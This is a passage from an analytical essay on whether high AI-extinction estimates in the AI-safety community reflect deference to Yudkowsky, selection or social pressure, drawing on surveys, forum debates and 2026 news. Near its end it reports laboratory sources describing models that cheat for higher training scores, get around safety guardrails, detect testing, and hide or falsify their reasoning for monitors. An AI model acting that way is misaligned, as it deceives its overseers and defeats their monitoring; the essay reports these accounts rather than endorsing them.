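All this testimony is about dates. For p(doom) itself, the main evidence is the response to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", published in April 2022. In reflections added to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel observed that the essay had provoked a big reaction without containing any significant new arguments, and that he couldn't imagine a similar essay by anyone else having nearly as much impact. He concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence the community over and above his arguments. He added that people sometimes mention Yudkowsky's reputation or track record as one reason for their views, and he thought it natural and rational for newcomers to defer to Yudkowsky.

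One commenter under the post disputed the inference. In late 2021 MIRI had published a long series of conversations in which Yudkowsky explained why he thought alignment was hard, and by September of that year he was already saying similar things about the chance of doom. His readers might therefore have been responding to arguments they already knew. The commenter added that the essay was mostly about rationalisation and ethics, so it gave people plenty to react to besides the estimate. Another commenter answered that people can read the arguments and still rely on Yudkowsky to weigh them, because of his status, his confidence, his emotive style, or his references to complicated models that he often leaves unexplained. The second commenter also doubted that many people had read the conversations, which were very long and badly organised and had no summaries.

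The essay can also be read as a respected researcher telling the public how bleak he now thought the situation was, which a sensible person would take into account. Doing so is still deference, so on this reading Garfinkel is right about the influence, but it was not excessive.

Whether the reaction to the essay was excessive depends on how much readers already knew. Someone who had taken account of Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2021 should barely have changed their estimate on hearing it again, and one commenter was surprised that the essay had changed anyone's idea of what he believed, since he was usually pessimistic. For someone who knew only that he worried about AI, learning that he thought survival was unattainable was real evidence. Nobody seems to have recorded readers' estimates before and after the essay, so the two groups can't be told apart. It is also unclear how much of the reaction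 was distress rather than changed probabilities.

Some people who might be expected to reject Garfinkel's broader claim support it. One commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's view that AI will probably kill everyone soon, agreed without qualification that deference to him has a significant influence on many people's views. Another forum user, who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015, recalled that his account of unfriendly AI had made sense at the time, but said they had mostly been deferring to him after noticing "how much smarter he was than me on these things".

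The fullest account of the mixture comes from Yitz (2022), a newcomer to the rationalist community, who wrote *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky* nine days after "Death With Dignity" appeared. Yitz was freaked out by the despair spreading through the community, and thought it wise to be concerned when smarter people are scared, even without fully understanding the danger. Yitz was equally wary of following the crowd, and was unimpressed by Yudkowsky's announcement that he had tried to solve the problem and failed. The post listed nine assumptions that the pessimists seemed to be making and asked for the best case for each.

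One of the nine was that the arguments had not convinced most AI researchers. Yitz took this as a warning, since a strong enough case ought to have persuaded them. Yudkowsky joined the discussion and objected that no amount of education would help when nobody had a solution to teach. After a long answer from another user, Yitz accepted four of the assumptions and most of two more, but still doubted that an AI would end up with values unlike ours and could not understand why anyone felt so hopeless.

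## Do the estimates look copied?

If most of the community had taken its estimates from Yudkowsky, the figures would cluster near his, which is above 95%. They would cluster most tightly among people who had worked with him or at MIRI, and they would rise when he announced that he had become more pessimistic. If people had instead reasoned independently, their estimates would vary widely because the question is so uncertain, and some people with no connection to the founders would be as worried as those who know them.

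These signs can mislead. Someone who starts at 5% and gives Yudkowsky's 95% a weight of just over a fifth ends at about 25%, which looks like an independent opinion. People who have never met can also give similar estimates because they use the same method, as Barnett's judges of chickens do. How estimates change over time is a better guide, since a copied estimate should change when its source does.

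### Safety researchers, 2021 to 2026

The newest figures from inside the field come from AI safety leaders. Before they met in February 2026, the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34% and the median of 25% mentioned earlier. The middle half lay between 14% and 50%, and the most common answers were in the twenties. Nine people, or 15%, gave 70% or more.

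The estimates vary widely and centre far below Yudkowsky's figure. Some of the variation comes from the wording of the question. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and another did not count it as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped the future. The results also depend on who attended. A commenter divided the people who care about existential risk into five groups, one of them around MIRI, and an attendee thought that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. If few people from MIRI came, the survey largely missed the people most likely to think catastrophe nearly certain.

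Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, ran an earlier survey in the first half of 2021, about a year before "Death With Dignity". He wrote to roughly 117 people who researched long-term AI topics at half a dozen organisations, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

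So the middle estimate was about the same in 2021 and 2026, although Yudkowsky and Soares published their bleakest work in between. The comparison is rough, because Bensinger set no deadline, counted any drastic loss of value, and surveyed a different set of people. But if the community took its number from Yudkowsky, its estimates should have risen a lot after April 2022, and there is no sign that they did.

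Newcomers looking for a figure to copy would also have found low ones. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, part of the effective altruism movement, put the risk of a severe or existential AI catastrophe within 100 years at 1% to 10%. In 2020 Ord gave 10% for this century. Bensinger complained in 2021 that effective altruists had a record of understating the risk in public. He had guessed in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems above 10%.

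Junior people, whom Garfinkel worried about most, do seem alarmed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters who were mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. But a 10% threshold can't distinguish followers of Yudkowsky from followers of Ord.

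### Near-certainty and MIRI

The claim of copying has most support when applied to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. In the discussion under Yitz's post in April 2022, one commenter wrote that such views came "largely" from Yudkowsky "and some MIRI people", and that most alignment researchers at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic disagreed. The commenter, who was also worried about a big risk, later described a cluster of people who put humanity's chance of success at around 1%, "with a lot of epistemic deference involved". The only evidence the commenter offered for the deference was that it was visible on LessWrong.

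Others objected. One had recently been to a lunch for 10 to 15 people who put the probability of doom above 75%, including at least one each from DeepMind, Bostrom's institute, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. But many of the guests had worked for MIRI or dealt with it, so the lunch is weak evidence that the view arose independently elsewhere. Another commenter guessed that about 35% of people working full-time on alignment because of existential risk would put the probability above 80%. A third commenter would have bet at 2 to 1 that the share was lower.

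The claim about deference and the 35% guess are both impressions, but Bensinger's survey provides some evidence on them. Of the 27 respondents who did a lot of technical safety work, three (11%) gave an answer above 80% to at least one of his questions, and at least two of those three were at MIRI. If the true share had been 35%, a random sample of 27 would contain three or fewer such people only about one time in 200. His respondents were not a random sample, and researchers may have become more pessimistic in the following year, but the survey is still evidence against the 35% guess. It also fits the claim that the most extreme estimates cluster around MIRI, though it can't show whether the people there deferred to Yudkowsky, were persuaded by him, or joined because they already agreed.

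The highest public estimates show a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven well-known people, shown below with each person's links to the founders.

| Person | Estimate | Connection with the founders or their circle |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | Former visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% | Founder |
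| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | above 80% | Credits 80,000 Hours with steering him to AI safety |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | Criticised MIRI in 2012; his organisation later funded it |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013 |
| Elon Musk | 10–30% | Recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Wrote a safety paper with Christiano in 2016 |
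| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% | Met the arguments through another researcher's book |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Had met Bostrom by 2015 |
| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 10% | Donor to MIRI |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% | Public critic of their views |

The two people who are nearly certain of doom have both worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI. Among the others, closeness to the founders doesn't predict the estimate well. Christiano knows Yudkowsky's arguments as well as almost anyone and has argued with him about them for years, yet his estimate is about half as high as theirs. Buterin gave money to MIRI and his estimate is 10%. The list mixes definitions of doom and includes only famous people, so we can't conclude much from it. Five of the eleven estimates do cluster between 10 and 30%, but if those five people are copying anyone, they are copying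 one another's moderate figures.

### Researchers outside the community

Concern now extends well beyond people who read LessWrong. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. That is a view about policy, and someone with a p(doom) of 5% could easily hold it.

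High estimates turn up among the interested public too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, with the median in the 40–60% band. These figures are about ten times the usual median among AI researchers. However, the audience had chosen to attend, the question referred to "unimpeded" AI development, and people picked from bands. An answer near 50% may also mean "I don't know".

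That median comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace leads it, and MIRI hosted it in its early years, so its questions come from people who know the founders well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which went to about 20,000 authors and received 2,778 responses. Each respondent randomly received one of three similar questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The version with no deadline had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, close to the 100-year figures given earlier. Another version had a median of 10%. In the no-deadline version, the mean is about three times the median, which implies that a minority of ordinary machine-learning researchers gave very high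 answers.

Another question in the same survey asked about extremely bad outcomes if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers from 12 June to 3 August 2022, just after Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" and *AGI Ruin*. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5%, the same as in the 2016 and 2023 surveys, so it did not rise after the essays. This is weak evidence about people who read the essays, because most of the researchers probably never did.

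Critics have questioned how representative the respondents are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 15% of those contacted took part, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She also reported that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

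People in that group had discussed the subject a few times at most, so few of them can have picked up a number from Yudkowsky. A p(doom) of around 5% therefore doesn't require deference to him. But a person who has barely considered a question may choose 5% as a convenient way to say "unlikely, though I wouldn't rule it out". Probably few of these respondents reached 5% by working through an argument.

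A team at University College London got a very different impression by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not". According to Grace, the London team had a response rate of 4%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation. But they suggest that researchers seldom think of extinction first unless somebody asks them about it.

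In a 2025 study, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety arguments. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the assumption in *AGI Ruin* that almost any goal makes a system seek resources. People who know the term have usually met the founders' arguments in some form, so the link between familiarity and concern could reflect persuasion or deference. It could also arise because worried people seek out the literature.

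The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the closest there is to a direct test of whether people adopt one another's figures. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on various dangers to humanity. Over several months they gave estimates, saw one another's reasoning, argued in teams and revised their figures. The superforecasters ended with a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the experts with 3%. Neither group moved much towards the other, even though the organisers paid people for being persuasive. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

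The tournament shows that intelligent people can know that others' estimates differ from theirs by a factor of eight and still barely adjust their own. But the superforecasters had little reason to look up to the experts, and a newcomer to LessWrong has more reason to look up to Yudkowsky.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio matter here because they are eminent enough to hold a view without anyone's approval. Both did foundational work on neural networks, and both became publicly alarmed in 2023, about two decades after Yudkowsky. Hinton left Google that year and said he had changed his mind about how soon AI might surpass people. His own research had led him to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains, because many copies of one model can learn different things and share all of it at once.

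Hinton had known about the founders' worry for years. At a meeting in London in 2015, Bostrom asked him why he continued his research, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Evidence about the technology later turned him into a campaigner, which hearing the case from a founder had not done.

His numbers point the same way. His high estimate was his independent impression, and deference to less worried people brought his reported figure down.

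Bengio, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, had more contact with the literature. He had read *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses Bostrom's arguments. But he says ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made him take the danger to heart. So he met Bostrom's argument through Russell and weighed it for himself when the systems improved. That is the kind of agreement Goldman thinks should count, because Bengio could well have found the argument unconvincing, and for several years he had not acted on it.

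Hinton and Bengio are also not fully independent of each other. They have been colleagues for decades and shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. But LeCun has the same training, knows the same systems and puts the risk below 0.01%, so their shared background didn't oblige Hinton and Bengio to agree. The safest reading is that the two provide something between one and two independent judgements, and that these support serious concern but not near-certainty.

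### Laboratory staff in 2026

On 7 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported Coxon's complaint that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, and many readers learned from it that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction.

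Coxon's best-known sentence reported that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This testimony about opinion in the laboratories adds little for someone who already knew the surveys. He gave no probability, but his own reasons appear in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said that models can now detect when they are being tested, and that he had seen this daily in his work. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in oversight. He gave up unvested shares to leave, which makes a publicity stunt unlikely. He also cited industry leaders who are on record about extinction, so his view rested partly on theirs.

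Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". Hubinger is much closer to the founders than Coxon. He was a research fellow at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and he was lead author of an influential 2019 paper, written partly with a MIRI colleague, on how a trained system could acquire goals its makers never intended. If closeness to MIRI were enough to transmit Yudkowsky's near-certainty, Hubinger ought to share it. "Greater than 10 percent" is only a lower bound, and his estimate for the whole century may be far higher, but it would be an odd way to express near-certainty.

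Nolan observed that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that machine-learning researchers gave AI Impacts in 2022 when asked about losing control of advanced AI. But Hubinger's figure covers a single decade and the survey question set no deadline, so his estimate is much more alarming and the two are less alike than they look.

Other laboratory researchers spoke up that week. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Nanda was once an intern at Bostrom's institute. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people see the most capable models and the worst incidents, but they have also spent the longest among worried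 colleagues, so their greater concern could come from evidence or from deference.

Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the same week, had long been one of the leading moderates. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he said he expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. The second statement is conditional and doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build it that way.

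These statements came close together, each after the speaker had seen others make theirs, so their timing was not independent, even if the beliefs were. Public petitions have the same weakness, because people either sign or don't, and later signatories can see who signed before them. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge. That is a good reason to sign, but it also means a signature partly reflects what the signatory wants others to see.

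The most recent account of opinion inside the laboratories is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can safely be released. Her sources described models that cheat to earn higher scores in training and get around safety guardrails in the process. Some models also hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

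Yudkowsky had no such observations when he formed his view, so in that respect the employees have evidence of their own. But their interpretation of it owes more to him. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully" and that many current safety methods would then fail, which is close to the central argument of *AGI Ruin*. The employees are also judging the same few models and discussing them with one another, so the two dozen sources provide far fewer than two dozen independent judgements. They disagree about how bad things are. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Mills doesn't give any probabilities or say how many employees hold each view.

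## Could selection and social pressure explain high estimates without deference?

A group's estimates can be too high even if every member reached theirs alone. People choose whether to work on AI risk, and those who think the danger is remote rarely do. Those who do then work among people who share their concern, so a high estimate comes to feel normal and a low one awkward to admit. Selection and social pressure could produce much of what looks like deference, including the cluster of people around MIRI who are nearly certain of catastrophe.

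Nuño Sempere, a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, gave the fullest version of this explanation in January 2023, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He puts the chance of doom at about 10%, but thinks that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes at 70 or 80% or more are probably wrong. He also warned that he was partly arguing against a version of the pessimists' view that he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, and that perhaps nobody still held.

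### Who joins

Suppose 100 people hear the case for AI risk and each independently estimates the probability of catastrophe. The true probability is 10%, and their estimates average 10%, so the group is unbiased. Suppose also that the estimates follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, so the share of people above any figure *x* is (1 − *x*)⁹. Half the group is then below about 7%, and a few people are much more worried. Only those above 25% consider the danger serious enough to change careers.

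The share above 25% is 0.75⁹, or 7.5%, so seven or eight of every 100 people join the field. With this distribution, the average estimate among people above a threshold *t* is *t* + (1 − *t*)/10, or 32.5% when *t* is 25%. The field's average estimate is more than three times what it should be, even though nobody copied anyone else's.

A bigger audience doesn't change the members' average. If 10,000 people hear the case, about 750 join and their average is still 32.5%. An onlooker who meets only the members finds 750 independent judgements in rough agreement, and never hears from the 9,250 people who didn't join.

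The result depends on how strict the filter is and how widely opinions vary. If a person's chance of joining rises in proportion to their estimate, the field's average is about 18%. If opinions vary more, with the log-odds following a bell curve centred on 10% and 16 of the 100 people above 25%, those 16 average about 38%. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a mean estimate of 34%, against 14 to 16% among machine-learning researchers, so selection of ordinary strength could explain a gap of that size.

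Selection doesn't explain very high estimates as easily. In the first version of the example, about one member in 3,800 would give an estimate above 70%, and in the version with wider opinions fewer than one in 50 would. Nine of the 59 safety leaders gave an estimate that high. Selection can explain those nine only if many people were already that alarmed before they joined. Otherwise, something raised their estimates afterwards, which could have been evidence, argument, deference or the influence of the people around them.

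### Which arguments get made

Sempere thinks selection also affects the arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing persuasive reasons to fear AI, and no community has put the same effort into reasons against. He quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christian doctrine than attacking it, so even a fair-minded reader finds that the defenders can answer every common objection and that their opponents have never heard of the best arguments.

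In AI risk, the missing opponents are the people who "bounce off". Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million is unlikely to spend years explaining why. A neuroscientist or a machine-learning engineer may leave with a half-formed objection that a specialist can easily rebut, but that might have become much stronger with years of work. The forecaster who drew the comparison conceded that it would apply equally to people defending evolution against creationism and to new scientific theories that turned out to be right. So members can't treat their success in arguments as strong evidence that they are right, though the imbalance doesn't show that they are wrong.

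Selection also distorts conversations with newcomers. Sempere paraphrases enthusiasts who say that each new person has their own peculiar reason for rejecting the case, and that they can win each one over in individual conversations. Suppose an advocate knows ten good arguments for danger, and ten newcomers each know one good objection, all different. Suppose also that each argument multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 1.5, each objection divides them by 1.5, and everyone starts at a probability of 10%. Each newcomer who hears all ten arguments and can answer with only her own objection ends at 81%. If the newcomers had pooled their objections, the two sides would have cancelled out and everyone would have ended at 10%.

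None of the ten newcomers defers to the advocate, because each weighs the reasons. By the usual definition, 81% is their independent impression, but they formed it from an unrepresentative sample of the reasons.

As a partial correction, the economist Philip Trammell had argued that popular disagreement with specialists often deserves a lot of weight, even when the objections sound insane, because it is informative that so many people haven't bothered to engage. Eli Lifland, another Samotsvety forecaster, quoted this argument in July 2022 among his reasons for hesitating about high estimates and short timelines, and he considered it a legitimate concern. He was also uneasy that the story resembles a religious one, in which something very powerful is coming soon and will bring either near-utopia or death, depending on what people do now.

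But when Lifland separated the hesitations that should affect his estimate from those that shouldn't, he found that many of the second kind had been lowering it. He wanted children and found it hard to accept that AI might be the most likely reason for them to die young. He enjoyed being a contrarian among effective altruists. He also liked to be proved right, but someone who predicts extinction can be embarrassed if wrong and would probably not be alive to enjoy being right. He had distrusted AI experts who worried, because the conclusion made their own subject important, and non-experts who worried, because they didn't know enough. He then noticed that this left nobody whose worry he would have accepted. Lifland concluded that AI was the largest existential risk by a substantial margin, and in 2025 he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, in one of which an AI exterminates humanity.

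### Moving to the Bay Area

Sempere observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many leading laboratories and safety organisations are based, often raise their estimates of the risk. He suspects that prominent people there treat short timelines and high estimates as the rational position, so newcomers gain socially by being persuaded and by coming up with more arguments for it. He adds that taking people out of their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept their hosts' unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

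Sempere was drawing partly on his own time at ESPR, a rationality camp for young people. Until 2019 the camp was part of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which also runs workshops for adults. Sempere quotes a CFAR co-founder, who had since left, as saying that the workshops aimed, usually covertly, to make people scared about AI risk and possibly to recruit them to projects like MIRI's. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments that he had attended two workshops and found neither dishonest, though he thought the co-founder's account was unfortunately realistic. An instructor told Sempere that ESPR had separated from CFAR and had been trying to correct such problems.

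People who move to the Bay Area for a job in AI safety were probably becoming more worried before they moved. Once there, they also meet engineers who know what the newest systems can do, so some of the change may be a response to evidence. To tell these effects apart, a researcher would need people's estimates from before and after the move, and estimates from similar people who did not move, but nobody seems to have collected them.

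Some outsiders already allow for this effect. A commenter who worked at 80,000 Hours found the arguments of highly worried experts persuasive, but lowered their own estimate to about 5% because of concerns like Sempere's. The commenter noted that if outsiders routinely discount what they hear from the Bay Area, people there have a reason to state more extreme figures, so that the discounted number comes out where they want it. Another reader agreed that the incentive exists but didn't see anyone acting on it. That reader was also suspicious of the 5% figure, because with so much uncertainty, estimates should differ by factors of a thousand or more, yet hardly anyone in these discussions says 0.1%.

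### Long chains and loose concepts

People can also make the same mistake because they follow the same reasoning. Sempere distrusts long arguments built from imprecise concepts such as "AGI" or "superintelligence". MIRI began work in the 2000s, before deep learning, the method behind current AI, became dominant. Many of the arguments he absorbed seemed to assume a mathematically ideal reasoner, or a much stronger version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that improved its own rules. He thinks some of the old worries apply to current systems, but he isn't sure which.

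He accepts that an arbitrarily capable machine would be extremely dangerous, but he doubts that much follows from this about the next few decades, since the danger may first appear in weaker forms that people can learn from. He compares the reasoning to a neat argument economists have long made for taxing land value, which is that the supply of land is fixed, so a tax can't discourage anyone from producing it. That argument has persuaded many people, but it leaves out awkward questions such as how officials would value a site separately from its buildings.

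As a remedy, Sempere proposes estimating separately how likely a model is to be right and what the risk is if it is wrong. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of doom, its concepts have a 60% chance of being sound, and the risk would be 10% if they were not. The overall estimate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. His impression is that the most worried people often skip this step and report the 90%.

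The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated the risk by listing steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur and multiplying their probabilities, a method that tends to give lower figures. Soares argued that the method is biased, partly because disaster can happen in many ways. Sempere wanted to give some weight to both views, but felt pressure from the people around him to treat Carlsmith's method as debunked.

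Bensinger agreed that this would be a mistake. He thought Soares's arguments were good, and his p(doom) was relatively high partly because of them. But he thought "debunked" was too strong, and said that nobody should assume in advance that a risk has only one route or that it has many. When a group goes from "Soares has a good argument" to "Soares has settled it", its members have begun to defer, even if they can all repeat the argument.

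Katja Grace of AI Impacts described a related habit, in a remark that another reader quoted in the discussion. Her "weak guess" was that when people think about AI risk, "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". For example, if people can't delay AI forever, the delay is treated as no delay at all. She added that this was very possibly unfair. If she is right, the habit could mislead people who have never met, much as a shared method misleads Barnett's chicken judges.

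### Bensinger's reply

Bensinger thought that Sempere had identified real effects but exaggerated their size. He granted that there is some social distortion inside the community, but believed there is more in the opposite direction everywhere else. The idea of machines rising up and killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and he had found it hard to take seriously himself. He became better able to weigh the arguments on both sides once he had time to examine concrete scenarios and friends who would discuss them. On this account, a newcomer's estimate may rise in the Bay Area because ridicule no longer keeps it low. Bensinger also told Sempere that he was probably right about his own experience if he had found the risk easy to consider before he joined and now felt pressured to accept it.

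The history supports him about the outside world, where most AI scientists dismissed the subject for years. But the two pressures act on different people, so they don't cancel out and may even reinforce each other. If ridicule puts off everyone except the most convinced, it raises the threshold for joining, and with it the average estimate among those who join. If the threshold in the example above rises from 25% to 35%, only two people in 100 join, and their average estimate is 41.5%.

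Bensinger also rejected the comparison with apologetics. He said that effective altruists and rationalists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the field is old enough that people have put a lot of effort into both sides. Even if ten times as much work goes into finding reasons to worry, he argued, the imbalance matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He added that readers can examine the arguments themselves instead of wondering whether the whole planet has missed something important.

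This works well against the suspicion that people have overlooked a simple, decisive objection, but less well against Sempere's point about people who leave, because nobody can inspect an argument that its author never developed. Bensinger himself said that critics had mostly made the kind of shallow effort that goes into a newspaper column. Like anyone, he is also a poor judge of how hard his own community looks for its mistakes. The relevant arguments also change when the technology does. Bensinger thinks deep learning made the danger worse, because engineers understand and control so little of what happens inside the systems it produces. Sempere thinks it made some of the old arguments doubtful. The debate that took place before deep learning can't settle which of them is right.

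### One social circle

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, writers outside the field began to ask whether the people who warn about AI, pay for research on it and evaluate it all know one another. Ian Duncan, a software engineer, argued in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) that they do. He traces the loudest warnings to one internet subculture, about 25 years old, whose former members staff the laboratories, the safety institutes and the foundations that decide what counts as AI safety. He describes a social scene in which friendships, romances and funding overlap, but he doesn't allege a conspiracy.

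Duncan illustrates how the scene sustains belief with a winter ceremony that drew nearly five hundred people to a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Some of them worked for organisations that build AI or try to contain it. As a choir sang and the chandeliers dimmed, the organiser told the audience that he didn't think humanity would survive. Duncan remarks that the evening offered what religions do, including fellowship, ritual and a shared story. Someone whose friends, employer and annual celebration all come from one circle has a lot to lose by deciding that the danger is small, even if they have never deferred to anybody about the probability.

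The circle's closeness also affects how much weight its agreement deserves. According to the editors' summary in Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, the evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to the same core group of 40 or 50 acquaintances. The summary recommends compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication and outside oversight. Josh Marshall, founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, describes a similar overlap in its article *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* He groups rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists as the "REL nexus" and finds them everywhere among both AI's developers and those sounding the alarm. If he is right, a developer and a safety campaigner who give the same warning may both have learned it from the same community.

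In a follow-up essay, *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) tries to show how small the pool is. He calculates that someone who works closely with 150 people in each job and changes jobs every few years has about 600 colleagues after a decade. If each of them has 600 more, that makes 360,000, roughly the whole engineering workforce of the Bay Area. He admits that the sum ignores overlap, so it overstates how many people anyone can reach and understates how closely connected a small scene is. But the calculation is about acquaintance, and people who know one another can still disagree. Duncan moved to the Bay Area shortly before the pandemic, and the community struck him as a handful of crackpots.

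He also writes that opinion has shifted since then because the technology improved and made the crackpots look prescient, not because they became more persuasive. That counts against the idea that concern spread mainly through friendships, at least outside the original circle. Duncan replies that someone can be right that a technology will be powerful and wrong about what it will do, like the people who predicted in 1995 that the internet would bring a golden age of informed democracy.

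Many readers took Duncan's first essay as one long personal attack. He replied that the worried community makes two claims that need different treatment. The first is that the public should trust its members to keep AI safe. He considers their track record relevant to that claim, as references are to a job application. The second is that AI will probably kill everyone, which he accepts has to be argued on its merits. He thinks this claim is wildly overconfident at best, and he calls the published probabilities "vibes with a percent sign" because there is no record of similar events to check them against. Without such a record, social influence can move the estimates more, but it can move them down as well as up. Duncan's own comparison, with an asteroid strike, is reassuring because astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe.

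The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar complaint. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review by Robbins (2026), says he described such odds as "moods with decimal points". His target was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the rationalist community's best-known bloggers, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. In an earlier email about AI risk, Pinker had blamed the community's way of reasoning, which he thought compounded ignorance with every hypothetical link. He called this an occupational hazard of a "community" that distinguishes itself by raw brainpower.

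Alexander objected to arguments of this sort, accusing Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) replied that he was attacking ideas, not people, though he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. He also declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate, partly because the choice of audience biases the result. Sempere makes a similar complaint about selection in the AI safety field.

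Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. His case needs only the premise that each generation of AI is more capable than the last, with no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. By his account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable than it already was, and each time it did. That doesn't vindicate anyone's p(doom), since a more capable AI need not be lethal. But Pinker had no job, friendships or reputation in the AI safety community to protect, and he still underrated the technology.

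## Does Yudkowsky's forecasting record justify extra trust in his estimate?

Anyone who defers to Yudkowsky on p(doom) is trusting his judgement of how a new technology will develop, and he has published forecasts of that kind since the late 1990s. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel picked out six items from that record, and regarded the first two as fairly clear failures and the next three as open to dispute. The sixth is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the other five into account.

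### Two early forecasts that failed

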